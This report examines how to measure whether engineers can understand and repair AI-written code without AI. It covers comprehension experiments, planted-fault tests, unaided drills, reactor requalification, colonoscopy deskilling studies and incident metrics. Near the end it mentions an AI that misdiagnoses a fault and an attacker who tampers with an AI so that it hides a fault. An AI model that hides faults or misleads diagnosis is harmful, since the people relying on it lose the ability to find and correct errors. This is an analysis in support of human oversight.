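Balepur and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on 12 questions about their own websites. When everyone had to add features without the agent, the agent group started with better code but understood it less, and their lead mostly disappeared.

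The gap appeared in three of the four types of question: which elements were in the code, which of two equivalent snippets was the student's own, and what a snippet was for. It did not clearly appear in the fourth type, the closest to repair, where students had to predict how the website would change if someone altered a snippet. Students also answered without seeing most of their code, whereas an engineer repairing a system can look at it. The agent group would therefore probably struggle less with a repair than its low overall score suggests.

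Two experiments with existing applications found no clear loss of understanding. In one, Qiao and colleagues gave 15 graduate students a sports website of 3,818 lines. Each student added one feature without AI and then another with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and took a comprehension test after each. With Copilot, they worked about twice as fast on the first part of the task, and their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automated tests, compared with 4.2 without it. They scored an average of 7.27 out of 15 on comprehension with Copilot and 7.86 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, students already knew the website better by the time they used Copilot, which should have raised their scores on the second test.

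*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the other experiment, which had 21 participants. According to Oertel and colleagues, it found no major difference in comprehension between working with AI and working without it. But participants who let the AI steer their work did well only while they had the AI, and struggled to explain the code or apply what they had learned to another task.

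| Experiment | People | What the test covered | Effect of AI on understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35, mixed | A short program they had just produced | Worse than writing alone |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | A library they had just learned | Worse |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | A small website they had just built | Worse with an agent than with a limited chatbot |
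| Qiao and colleagues | 15 graduate students | A website somebody else had written | No clear difference |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 developers | An application somebody else had written | No major difference |

One plausible explanation is that the first three tests covered what people had just written or learned, while the fourth covered a larger program that no participant had written. Adding 80 lines by hand may teach a student little about the other 3,700, in which case using AI instead would reduce their understanding less. The last two experiments are also the smallest and could have missed a moderate effect.

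AI help can even improve people's later performance without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a test without AI. Those who had previously had access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, a modest gain, and most of it remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

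A similar pattern appears within the programming experiments. In Shen and Tamkin's AI group, the four people who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code averaged 24% on the quiz. Two others, who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it, averaged 86%. In the Copilot experiment, students with higher comprehension scores went back 4.7 times as often as the others to look at code they had written. But these groups are tiny, and everyone chose how to use the AI, so the people who asked good questions may have understood more to begin with.

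The experiments agree more closely that finishing a task is a poor sign of understanding. One student in the Copilot experiment passed all 13 automated tests but scored 5 out of 15 for comprehension. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, how well a student's website worked barely helped predict how well the student understood it, once the researchers had accounted for background knowledge and type of AI. If the agency's engineers deliver working changes every week with an agent's help, that is weak evidence that they could repair the system without the agent.

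### Asking people how well they understand

Asking engineers to rate their own understanding would take much less work than testing it. Oertel and colleagues asked for ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 before the search for faults. Each extra point was associated with about 20% less time to find each fault, although the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 35%.

The ratings were much less useful for telling the two kinds of code apart. Of the 33 people with usable ratings, 18 gave the same score to the code they wrote alone and the code they wrote with AI, 12 rated their solo code higher, and three rated the AI-assisted code higher. All 33 gave their solo code a 4 or 5, and 27 also gave the AI-assisted code a 4 or 5. A manager who saw only these ratings would conclude that most people understood both programs well.

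Yet when the interviewer asked about generated code in general, all the participants agreed they understood it less well than code they wrote themselves. Some said the programs in the experiment were too short for the difference to matter. People may recognize a general problem but not notice it in the code in front of them.

Developers also admit to gaps in their understanding when asked about past work. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh. Ninety-three percent agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterward, and 99% had accepted AI-written code that turned out to contain a subtle bug. The survey shows that such gaps are common among these developers, but an assessor can't use it to identify which modules they don't understand.

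A 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives another reason to be cautious about people's ratings of their own understanding. Experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI but believed that it had made them faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, and Balepur and colleagues note that METR later recognized flaws in the evaluation, such as selection bias, so the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The misjudgment is still relevant because the developers were wrong about how long their own work had taken, which is easier to observe than how well they understood something. But speed and understanding are different, so the trial doesn't show how far off ratings of understanding would be.

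The participants in these studies also had no job at stake. An engineer at the invented agency may worry that rating their understanding of the deductions module at 2 will make them look incompetent, so low ratings are more informative than high ones. If all six engineers give a module a low rating, the agency can start training people without waiting for a test, but it still needs to test them if they all give the module a 5.

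Seniority is not a good substitute either. Latif and colleagues found that developers' understanding depended on whether they had written the code or shared the conventions behind it, not on their seniority. Among Oertel's participants, each additional year of professional experience was associated with slightly slower fault-finding, after adjusting for self-rated skill.

### From a short program to ten modules

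These experiments scored individuals, but the invented agency needs to know whether a team understands a whole system. Suppose an assessor plants one fault in each of the ten modules of a copy of the system. All six on-call engineers look for every fault, working separately and without AI. A fault counts as covered if at least one engineer finds it within the time allowed. In this example, the team covers 8 of the 10 faults.

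Covering eight faults out of ten seems close to the agency's target of nine in ten, but ten faults are a very small sample of everything that could go wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the team's true success rate runs from about 44% to 97%, so the team might miss more than half of all new faults or very few. At a true rate of 44%, the team would have only about a 2.5% chance of covering eight or more of the ten faults, and at 97% it would have about the same chance of covering eight or fewer.

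Even a perfect score of 10 out of 10 would give a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 100%. The team would have to find 29 out of 29 faults to show with 95% confidence that it can find at least 90% of faults, because a team with a true rate of 90% would find all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a team is getting better or worse. A team that always has a 70% chance of finding a fault would score 8 or more out of 10 in 38% of tests and 6 or fewer in 35%. If the agency's score drops from 8 to 6 next year, the drop may be due to chance. The agency could combine several rounds that use different faults. A total of 24 out of 30 would narrow the interval to between 61% and 92%, provided the team's knowledge stayed about the same throughout.

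The individual misses are useful despite this uncertainty, because the agency can start by training people on the two modules that nobody could repair in the test. One missed fault doesn't prove that nobody understands the module, but it's a better reason to investigate than an old commit date.

A more serious problem is that "at least one of six" is easier to meet than the agency's original requirement that any two of the six be able to repair the system. Suppose the engineers' individual results were as follows. The last column counts how many of the 15 possible pairs include at least one person who found the fault.

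| Engineers who found the fault | Number of modules | Pairs that include one of them, per module |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 of 15 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 of 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 of 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 of 15 |
| 4 | 1 | 14 of 15 |
| 5 | 1 | 15 of 15 |

Adding these up over the ten modules gives 81 successful combinations out of 150. The team as a whole covers 80% of the faults, but a randomly chosen pair would cover only 54% on average. Two people working together might find a fault that neither could find alone, so the real figure could be higher, which the assessor could check by testing some pairs. The agency should record who found each fault as well as whether anyone did.

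### Choosing the faults

A confidence interval also assumes that the planted faults are a fair sample of the faults the system might develop. Planting one fault per module gives the letter-printing module as much weight as the eligibility rules and leaves out all 45 boundaries between modules, where the double payments might have started. The assessor should add some boundary faults, such as an acknowledgment from the bank that arrives after the scheduler has timed out.

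The small changes that Oertel and colleagues used are easy to plant in any program and easy to score, but an engineer can often spot them by reading a single line. Participants found 67% of them in code they had never seen. If the agency used faults like these, its score of 8 out of 10 would be hard to distinguish from that of people new to the system. Any competent programmer could repair the system if real faults were equally easy to find, but an assessor can't assume that they are.

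The agency could give the same faults to capable engineers from elsewhere to find out how much the team's own knowledge contributes. If the outsiders find a fault just as quickly, it mainly tests general skill. More demanding faults might include a missing rule for an unusual household, or two modules that each work correctly but round amounts differently. Past incidents are a good source of ideas, as long as the assessor changes them enough that nobody can solve them from memory.

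In the experiment, participants knew which short program to inspect. The agency's engineers on call would start with a complaint that some households had received the wrong amount, so their test should start with one too. They also mustn't be able to look up the copy's latest changes or compare it with the live software, since either would reveal the fault without any diagnosis.

Whoever plants a realistic fault has to understand the module, and then can't take the test on it. If only one engineer understands the eligibility rules, the agency must choose between having that engineer write the test and having them take it. A retired colleague could help write the test, or an AI model could draft the faults. Balepur and colleagues used a model in a similar way, to fill in question templates using each student's code. They had an engineer review the templates and ran trial submissions to check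 the results.

Even a well-chosen fault tests only diagnosis under calm conditions, so a drill is needed to find out whether the team can restore the whole system under time pressure.

### Explaining code before it goes live

Some programmers want to test understanding continuously, as part of ordinary work. Several sources in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues propose requiring developers to explain a change before merging it. One suggests asking what the code does when all goes well, how it can fail, and why the developer chose this approach. Another describes setting up an AI agent to quiz developers about generated code and block the change until they can explain it.

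Such a check is well timed because the developer can still look into anything they don't understand. Tavantzis and colleagues recommend treating a poor explanation as a gap to close before merging, rather than as grounds for rejecting the change. But a good explanation shows only that one person understood the change at the time. A year later, that person may have forgotten it or left, and other changes may have altered how the code behaves.

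Another proposal in the review is a quarterly audit, in which the team lists the files that change most often, checks which of them AI wrote, and tests whether two engineers can explain each one. The invented agency could do this for its ten modules with 20 short interviews. But two engineers per module wouldn't be enough to meet the agency's target, because only 9 of the 15 pairs in the table would include at least one of them. Four engineers per module would raise this to 14 of 15, just over 93%.

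Practitioners proposed both checks, and the review reports no experiment that tested whether they prevent failed repairs or improve understanding. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from the agent users studied by Balepur and colleagues. The seven who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while the six who accepted changes automatically by sending another prompt averaged 62%. The seven also had more background knowledge, but still scored below the average for students who had used the chatbot. This suggests that reviewing code, at least as these students did it, may not replace the understanding that comes from writing it. None of them had to explain anything, though, so a demanding explanation check might work better.

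The amount of code is a practical obstacle. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build AI agents for software engineering. One said that a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines but could now reach 10,000 or 20,000, and that "People have started to give up" on reading them. If the agency kept producing code at that rate, its engineers would either delay the work or give explanations that nobody had time to check. Some of the review's sources therefore recommend limiting each change to what a person can review in one sitting.

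The interviewees mostly worked around the problem. Some handed maintenance back to AI, which 54% of respondents in a follow-up survey of 80 builders rated as effective. One interviewee proposed keeping good specifications and tests so that AI could regenerate the software when needed, which 67% rated as effective. Most practices that Lyu and colleagues asked about for other problems scored higher. Neither response would help the agency's engineers repair the payment system without AI.

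A developer can also easily pass an explanation check with an explanation that the AI wrote, so a short conversation is better evidence than a written form. The reviewer can ask the developer to predict what would happen if the bank's acknowledgment arrived twice, then run the copy to check the prediction.

Regular checks could discourage people from admitting what they don't know. Tavantzis and colleagues advise organizations to use comprehension scores only at team level and never to judge individual performance. But the agency needs individual results to work out which pairs can repair which modules. An outside assessor could keep those results confidential and tell managers only how many engineers had passed for each module and which modules no available pair could cover.

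## Running drills without AI or automation

An unassisted drill, in which staff work with AI or other automation switched off, demands more than a planted-fault test. The people on call start from a complaint and have to find the cause, write a fix, install it and get correct payments to the bank before the deadline. A team that knows every module can still fail because nobody remembers how to install software by hand, or because two engineers spend three hours on the same wrong idea.

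### Setting up a drill

To find out whether any two of its on-call engineers can repair a new fault without AI within eight hours, the invented benefits agency could run drills like this:

1. Someone outside the on-call team prepares a pool of faults that no procedure covers, including some at the boundaries between modules, and draws one at random.
2. The assessor lists the aids that the engineers can use and blocks the rest.
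3. Technicians set up a copy of the live software with made-up households and a simulated bank. They cut its connections to the real system, so that a bad fix can't pay anyone.
4. The assessor draws two engineers by lot. Managers left to choose would probably send their best people.
5. The agency decides how much warning to give.
6. Before the first drill, the agency writes down what counts as a repair, how many drills it will run and how many the engineers have to pass.
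7. An observer notes when the pair first looks at the right module, when they find the cause and when they restore correct payments. The observer gives no hints.
8. A different pair attempts the same fault with the usual AI tools.

A drill without AI has to block the AI features built into search engines, code editors and log-analysis tools, as well as the chat assistant and the coding agent. The agency would still have its AI-written manuals if the AI service went down, so a drill that imitates an outage should allow them, provided the engineers can open them without the service. But an AI model could write thousands of pages of troubleshooting instructions, and a pair who found the answer there would pass by following a procedure instead of making a diagnosis. The manuals may also repeat a misunderstanding that the same model built into the code. The agency should freeze its manuals before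 anyone chooses the fault, note which pages the engineers rely on, and run some of the drills without any AI-written material.

If the agency announces the exact date, engineers can study beforehand, so the drill measures them at their best. A surprise drill is more realistic, but people may mistake it for a real incident. A reasonable compromise is to announce that a drill will happen within the next month and to label every message as part of a drill.

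Different people must attempt each fault with and without AI, because a pair who have already repaired it know the answer. For each fault, the assessor randomly splits six engineers into three pairs. One pair tries to repair the fault without AI, another tries to repair the same fault with AI, and the third looks after the live system. Using 20 faults requires 40 drills, which could take up to 640 hours of engineers' time, or about 107 hours each.

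### Diagnosing a fault or rehearsing a script

Reactor operators in the US have to pass an operating test every year and a written exam in each training program, which lasts up to 24 months. The federal rule, eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, also lists 27 maneuvers and faults that operators must practice, in the plant or on a simulator, unless their plant has an approved alternative program. They practice responding to a loss of coolant or electrical power every year, and to a failed nuclear instrument every two years. Operators who work fewer than seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in a quarter must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning to normal duty.

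The plants mostly run these tests themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once concentrated on examining individual operators when their licenses came up for renewal. As NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-24* (1995) explains, a rule change let it focus on how well the plants test their own staff. NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024) tells inspectors what to check:

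- They calculate separate failure rates for individuals and for crews. A rate above 20% counts as a performance deficiency, and a rate of 50% or more on an exam can lead to a wider inspection of the plant's training.
- They check that people who failed received more training and passed a new test.
- They look for questions and scenarios that a plant has repeated too often. Crews take the test in different weeks, so plants typically write several versions.
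- They check that the simulator behaves like the real plant.

In fiscal year 2016, the NRC inspected these programs at about 45% of US power reactors and made nine findings, which concerned inaccurate simulators, poor or insecure exams, and inadequate plant procedures. An organization that runs its own drills could have any of these problems, so the invented agency would benefit from an outside inspector too.

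A reactor crew can pass an emergency test without finding out what broke. Massaiu (2016), in *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies*, explains that after the Three Mile Island accident the industry adopted procedures that start from symptoms, so operators use gauge readings to find the right steps. The group that maintains these procedures for most of the world's pressurized water reactors defines diagnosis as finding the appropriate guidance, which "does not require identification of the cause". That makes sense in a reactor, where cooling the core is more urgent than explaining the fault, but it means that even a perfect test result shows only that the crew can follow the procedure.

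Researchers can turn such a rehearsal into a test of diagnosis by hiding a symptom. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) describes experiments in which 14 crews in one study and four in another dealt with simulated accidents. (HRA, or human reliability analysis, estimates how often people make mistakes.) In the first study, crews lost the water supply to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The procedure told them to start emergency cooling when the water level fell below 12% in two of the three generators. The gauges worked in the easier version, but in the harder one two gauges stuck slightly above 12% while the generators emptied, so the crews never saw the readings that the procedure told them to act on.

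In this scenario and another with a hidden symptom, Massaiu reports, most crews that made their own decisions succeeded, while those that followed the procedures to the letter failed, typically by missing a time limit. A later experiment gave five US crews a coolant leak that their procedures could not stop. Massaiu lists 13 things that crews did beyond the procedures, such as sending someone to look or trying a valve again. One crew did 12 of them and another did only one. The results show that crews who would look alike in a standard test can differ greatly once the procedure stops working. They don't show that improvising is safer in general, because the researchers designed these situations so that following the procedures literally would cause trouble, and some of the crews' own decisions did harm.

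A drill can test the wrong skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues in which automation had left airline pilots' manual skills largely intact, but their awareness of the situation and their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next had declined. A drill that only asked those pilots to fly by hand would have missed the decline. Similarly, the agency's engineers might still write code well without AI but no longer know where to look for a fault.

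Grid operators rehearse a black start, the process of restarting a power grid after a total blackout. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so operators begin with the few that don't, use those to start others, and reconnect customers gradually to keep supply and demand in balance. In North America, the reliability standard EOP-005 requires restoration training every year and a test of each black-start generator at least once every three years. These exercises mostly rehearse a written plan. They can reveal a generator that won't start or control rooms that can't reach each other, but they test diagnosis only if the organizer adds a problem the plan doesn't anticipate, such as a switch that the control room shows as closed when it is open.

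Hospital staff practice working without electronic records by writing prescriptions, notes and test results on paper and entering them into the system afterward. The drill tests whether they can keep treating patients, but a hospital could pass even if nobody there could repair the record system. The invented agency's equivalent would be to send every household the same amount as last week. The agency should practice this too, because it gives the engineers more time, but shouldn't count it as a repair.

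### How many drills are enough

Suppose that a team fails a proportion *r* of all drills, and that one drill doesn't affect the next. The chance of passing *n* drills in a row is then (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance is 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Drills in a row without a failure | Failure rate still plausible |
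|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

At 95% confidence, 20 drills without a failure still allow a failure rate of about 14%, and ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59 drills without a failure. For its target of nine in ten, the agency would need 29 drills without a failure, the same number as with planted faults, or 46 drills with at most one failure. It has to choose between these rules before the drills start. If it plans 29 drills, fails one and then decides to run 17 more, the second chance to pass lowers its confidence below 95%.

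If all five of a reactor's crews pass this year's test, the reactor is in the top row of the table. The test is worth running because it identifies people who need more training, but it provides little evidence of how often crews would fail. The simulator studies had the same problem. When the researchers saw no failures in 10 attempts, their range of plausible failure rates still covered about three orders of magnitude.

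They learned more from each attempt by recording how crews succeeded or failed as well as whether they succeeded. To rank the tasks by difficulty, they considered near-failures, how much crews overran the time limit and the trouble crews had along the way. The agency's observer can do the same. A pair who take seven hours and 50 minutes to restore payments pass the drill, just like a pair who take one hour, but the agency should worry about the first pair.

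Drills also train the people who take part. After 59 drills, six engineers would be much better at unaided repair, so the combined score would not reflect their skill at either the start or the end. This matters less if the agency plans to keep drilling at the same rate, but if it stops, the score will soon be out of date.

### Interpreting the gap between assisted and unaided repair

In the invented example, the agency's pairs repair 19 of 20 faults with AI and 11 of the same 20 without it.

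| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Faults repaired | 19 of 20 (95%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 75% to 99.9% | 32% to 77% |

The unaided result misses the target, since even the top of its interval is below 90%. The assisted result is compatible with the target but doesn't prove that the agency meets it. If we treat the 40 drills as independent, the 95% interval for the 40-point gap between the two results runs from about 13 to 61 percentage points. AI almost certainly helps this team, but the agency can't tell whether the benefit is modest or large.

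The agency should also compare the two pairs' results on each fault. The pair with AI failed to repair one fault. If the pair without AI repaired it, the AI may have misled the pair using it, and the agency should study the record of that drill first. The pair with AI would then have repaired nine faults that the other pair did not. If neither pair repaired it, that number would be eight.

The gap alone does not show how much understanding the team has lost. The engineers may know the system well but search logs slowly by hand because they haven't done it for two years. The assessor can check by letting unaided pairs continue after the deadline. If they repair most of the remaining faults by the tenth hour, they mainly need practice or a way to gain time. If they are still stuck after two days, they probably lack knowledge. The agency also has no results from before it adopted AI, and the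 same team might have repaired 11 of 20 then too. To find out whether AI has made people worse at working alone, the agency would need measurements from before and after it arrived.

### Whether people get worse after AI arrives

The best-known measurements of this kind come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using such a tool in late 2021. The equipment then switched the AI on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with examinations done without AI in the three months after, leaving out each clinic's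 first 100 examinations in the later period. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterward, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men, but adjusting for age and sex did not remove the difference.

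Critics offer other explanations. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may just have changed their habits. Margondai and colleagues add that the study did not report inspection times and found no statistically significant fall in the number of adenomas per patient. That number did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, and a study this size could easily miss a real decline. Advanced adenomas per patient barely changed.

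Detection with AI in the second period was 25.3%, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. That is also below the 28.4% the doctors had earlier achieved alone. Lost skill could explain this if the AI made up for only part of the loss, but so could a heavier workload or a change in patients, either of which would lower detection both with and without AI. Replying to critics, Budzyń and two colleagues said the study was designed to generate hypotheses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, looked for direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI and found only this study.

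Pedersen, Mori and colleagues did not find the same effect in a prospective trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory result.

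| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly better or worse afterward than before. But the trial can't rule out a decline among the experienced doctors almost as large as the drop in Poland. The 95% interval for their odds ratio between the first and last phases runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the others had up to two years of extra practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

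The two studies also measured different things, as Pedersen and colleagues explain. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect may therefore be temporary, with doctors relying on the marks while they have them and recovering their old habits once they don't. That would be good news for a clinic that gives up AI, but not for the invented agency, whose engineers use AI every day and would lose it without warning on the night of an outage. They are more like the Polish doctors, so a drill should take place during a period of normal AI use. If the agency first gave its engineers two weeks to get used to working without AI, the drill would measure how well they work after adjusting, not how well they would handle a sudden loss.

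*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a third study, which ran for three years at one center with AI in half of the examination rooms. Pedersen and colleagues report that detection without AI did not decline there, though they warn that doctors may have improved with time anyway. The colonoscopy evidence shows that unaided performance can decline, but not that it usually does. It also concerns spotting something on a screen, a narrower task than tracing a fault through ten modules.

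Experiments outside medicine have mixed results too. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) cite research in which students with unrestricted access to an AI tool did better than their peers while they had it and worse once they didn't. In the experiments on learning and programming described earlier, people who had used AI did worse on some later tests without it and slightly better on one. Human-AI Coevolution, an online list of research, includes the April 2026 paper *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. If AI users do give up sooner, the observer at a drill should record whether a pair ran out of time or stopped trying.

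### Drills in which the AI is wrong

Switching AI off simulates an outage. A trickier failure is an AI model that keeps running but gives bad advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, November 2026) proposes a stress test for this. The tester measures how well people perform, makes the AI worse in a planned way, and then tracks how much performance they lose and how much they recover.

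Liu tried the method on data from earlier experiments. In one, people chose 30 chess moves with AI advice, and for one group the quality of the advice dropped from 80% to 20% after the twentieth move. That group chose good moves 69.6% of the time in the ten moves before the change, 20.8% in the next five and 32.8% in the last five. Dividing the last two figures by the first gives 0.30 and 0.47, so on average the group kept about 39% of its earlier performance. The moves people picked before seeing the advice did not get noticeably worse, so they still knew as much about chess as before but followed the AI.

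The 39% reflects both the loss of good advice and the harm from bad advice. Liu's second method isolates the harm from bad advice by comparing people's answers before and after they see a wrong recommendation. In a study of art judgments, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 34% after seeing a wrong recommendation from the AI. Dermatology professionals' accuracy fell from 51% to 44%. In the art study, people who did better with wrong advice tended to do worse when the AI was right, presumably because some of them distrusted it either way. Liu therefore recommends reporting performance with good advice alongside performance with bad advice, so that people don't get credit for ignoring the AI.

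The invented agency could add this to its drills by giving the third pair of engineers the same fault and an AI tool that confidently identifies the wrong module as the cause. Someone else would need to look after the live system that day. This drill may be more useful than the one without AI, since engineers who have no AI know they are on their own. Liu has tested the measures only on individual decisions, not on teams repairing software. The chess result also covers only ten moves after the change, so people might have recovered further with more time.

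### Finding people who will work without AI

Recruiting people for a drill without AI can be difficult. METR, the nonprofit whose 2025 trial found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI, struggled in 2026 to recruit developers willing to work without it. This problem can bias a drill's results as well as delay it. The people who still volunteer may be those who rely on AI least, so a study of volunteers could make unaided work look easier than it is for everyone else. Developers who can choose their own tasks may also leave out the ones they would hate to do without AI.

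The Polish clinics largely avoided this because when doctors had AI depended on the equipment. An employer can do something similar by making drills part of the job and choosing participants by lot. It should still record who was excused and why, because if two of the agency's six engineers are always on vacation when a drill comes up, the results cover only the other four.

### Whether unaided repair is the right target

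Some people think this effort preserves a skill nobody will need, because AI will be there when the system fails, just as calculators and autopilots are. In a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) say that people who hand a task to a reliable tool practice it less and put their attention elsewhere, which is not harmful in itself. The gains from AI can also be large. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals in which AI raised detection regardless of the doctor's skill. On this view, the agency should care about its 19 out of 20 and spend the 107 hours per engineer on making the AI service more reliable.

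AI can also recover some of what an organization has lost. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) describes hobbyists using AI to rebuild the source code of video games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years. An agency that had lost its source code might recover a readable version the same way. Hobbyists can check their work by comparing it with the original game, but a similar comparison wouldn't show an agency whether its original program was correct. If the original payment program pays some households twice, an exact reconstruction will too, and it won't show whether the odd rule in the deductions module was deliberate.

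The other side points out that AI can be missing exactly when people need it. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, gives the example of a cyberattack that cuts health professionals off from AI they have grown used to. An attacker could also tamper with the AI so that it hides the fault, or the AI may have caused the fault itself. An agent that misunderstood the eligibility rules when it wrote the module could misunderstand them again when an engineer asks it what went wrong, and only someone who understands the rules independently would notice.

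Much of this disagreement depends on a number that neither side usually states, which is how often AI would be unavailable or useless during a serious fault. Call it *u*. With the invented results, the agency fails to repair 5% of faults with AI and 45% without it, so its overall failure rate is:

0.05 × (1 − u) + 0.45 × u = 0.05 + 0.40u

If AI is missing in one incident out of 100, the rate is 5.4%, and unaided skill hardly matters. If it is missing in 20 out of 100, the rate is 13%. The agency meets its target of nine in ten as long as *u* is no more than 12.5%. *u* covers only the nights when the payment system is broken, and a network failure or an attack can disable both that system and the AI. This makes *u* higher than the AI service's ordinary downtime, so even a service that works 99.9% of the time may not keep *u* within the limit. The formula also treats useless AI as absent, although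 the chess results suggest that bad advice can be worse than none.

An average is also a poor guide to the worst case. If a failure disabled the same AI service at ten agencies, all ten would depend on their unaided engineers on the same night. If each agency's engineers repaired 55% of faults, four or five of the ten agencies could expect to miss their payments.

The agency could require unaided repair only for faults that stop payments altogether, require at least one person on each shift, rather than every pair, to have passed an unaided drill, or allow 24 hours instead of eight if it can send last week's amounts in the meantime. Van de Sande and colleagues, who see nothing wrong with handing work to AI, still want hospitals to schedule regular practice without it and to track performance with and without AI as separate indicators. The agency should do the same whether or not it agrees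 with them about handing work to AI, because a combined score would rise with every improvement in the AI, even if the engineers were becoming less able to work without it.

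## Learning from real failures and AI outages

A real incident can expose a gap in understanding that no assessor would have known to test. A drill covers only a fault that someone thought of, on a copy of the system that someone prepared. In an incident, nobody chooses the fault, and the repair depends on who is available, what the logs recorded and whether a supplier answers the phone. But assessors cannot rerun an incident with different engineers, and everyone who reviews it already knows what the fault was.

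### How to read an incident

A reviewer has to work out how people reached the diagnosis. Time-stamped messages are better evidence than interviews, because people who know how an incident ended may remember suspecting the right cause all along. The double payments at the invented benefits agency might leave this record:

| Question | Where to look | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Who first stated the correct cause? | Messages | The third engineer to join, at 2:40 a.m. |
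| From what evidence? | Logs that person opened | The scheduler had sent the bank the same batch twice |
| How many fixes failed first? | History of changes to the live system | Two |
| How often did someone pass the problem on? | Paging and chat records | Twice |
| What did the AI do? | Saved AI conversations | It blamed the deductions module, then wrote the fix once the engineer had explained the cause |

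None of these answers is conclusive alone. Two failed fixes may mean that the team was guessing, or that it tried quick, reversible remedies while it investigated. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* describes a team that counted "hops", the number of on-call engineers needed to resolve an incident. A high count could mean that nobody knew whom to ask, or that each engineer knew enough to recognize quickly that the fault lay in someone else's module.

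Courtney Nash, who worked on a public database of software incident reports called the VOID, recommends tracking how many people and teams an incident involved (*Rethinking Reliability*, conference talk, 2022). Nash also suggests counting near misses, though people may disagree about what qualifies. An engineer at the agency who spots a duplicate payment file before the bank acts on it shows the kind of understanding that the agency wants to measure, but no incident will be logged.

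Reviewers should separate incidents where someone found the cause from those where service came back without anyone finding it. Engineers often undo the latest change, which can end an outage even if nobody learns what was wrong. One article in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues suggests asking how often a team reverts code because nobody understood an unusual case.

### Recovery times and failure rates

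Many organizations summarize their incidents with averages instead. Practitioners in the same review propose two of these as signs of cognitive debt:

mean time to recovery = total time from the start of each incident to restored service ÷ number of incidents

change failure rate = changes that caused a failure in the live system ÷ all changes released

Losing understanding of a system could plausibly lengthen recovery from a single incident, since a fix that takes ten minutes when somebody understands the system may take four hours when nobody does. But incidents vary so much in length that the average recovery time can rise or fall by chance, even when understanding hasn't changed.

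Nash reports that most of the nearly 10,000 incidents in the VOID were short, but a few were extremely long. One company's average incident duration for a quarter looked terrible because updating some logs had taken 116 hours, though this hadn't worried the company much. Among about 7,000 incidents with severity ratings, Nash found no meaningful link between duration and severity.

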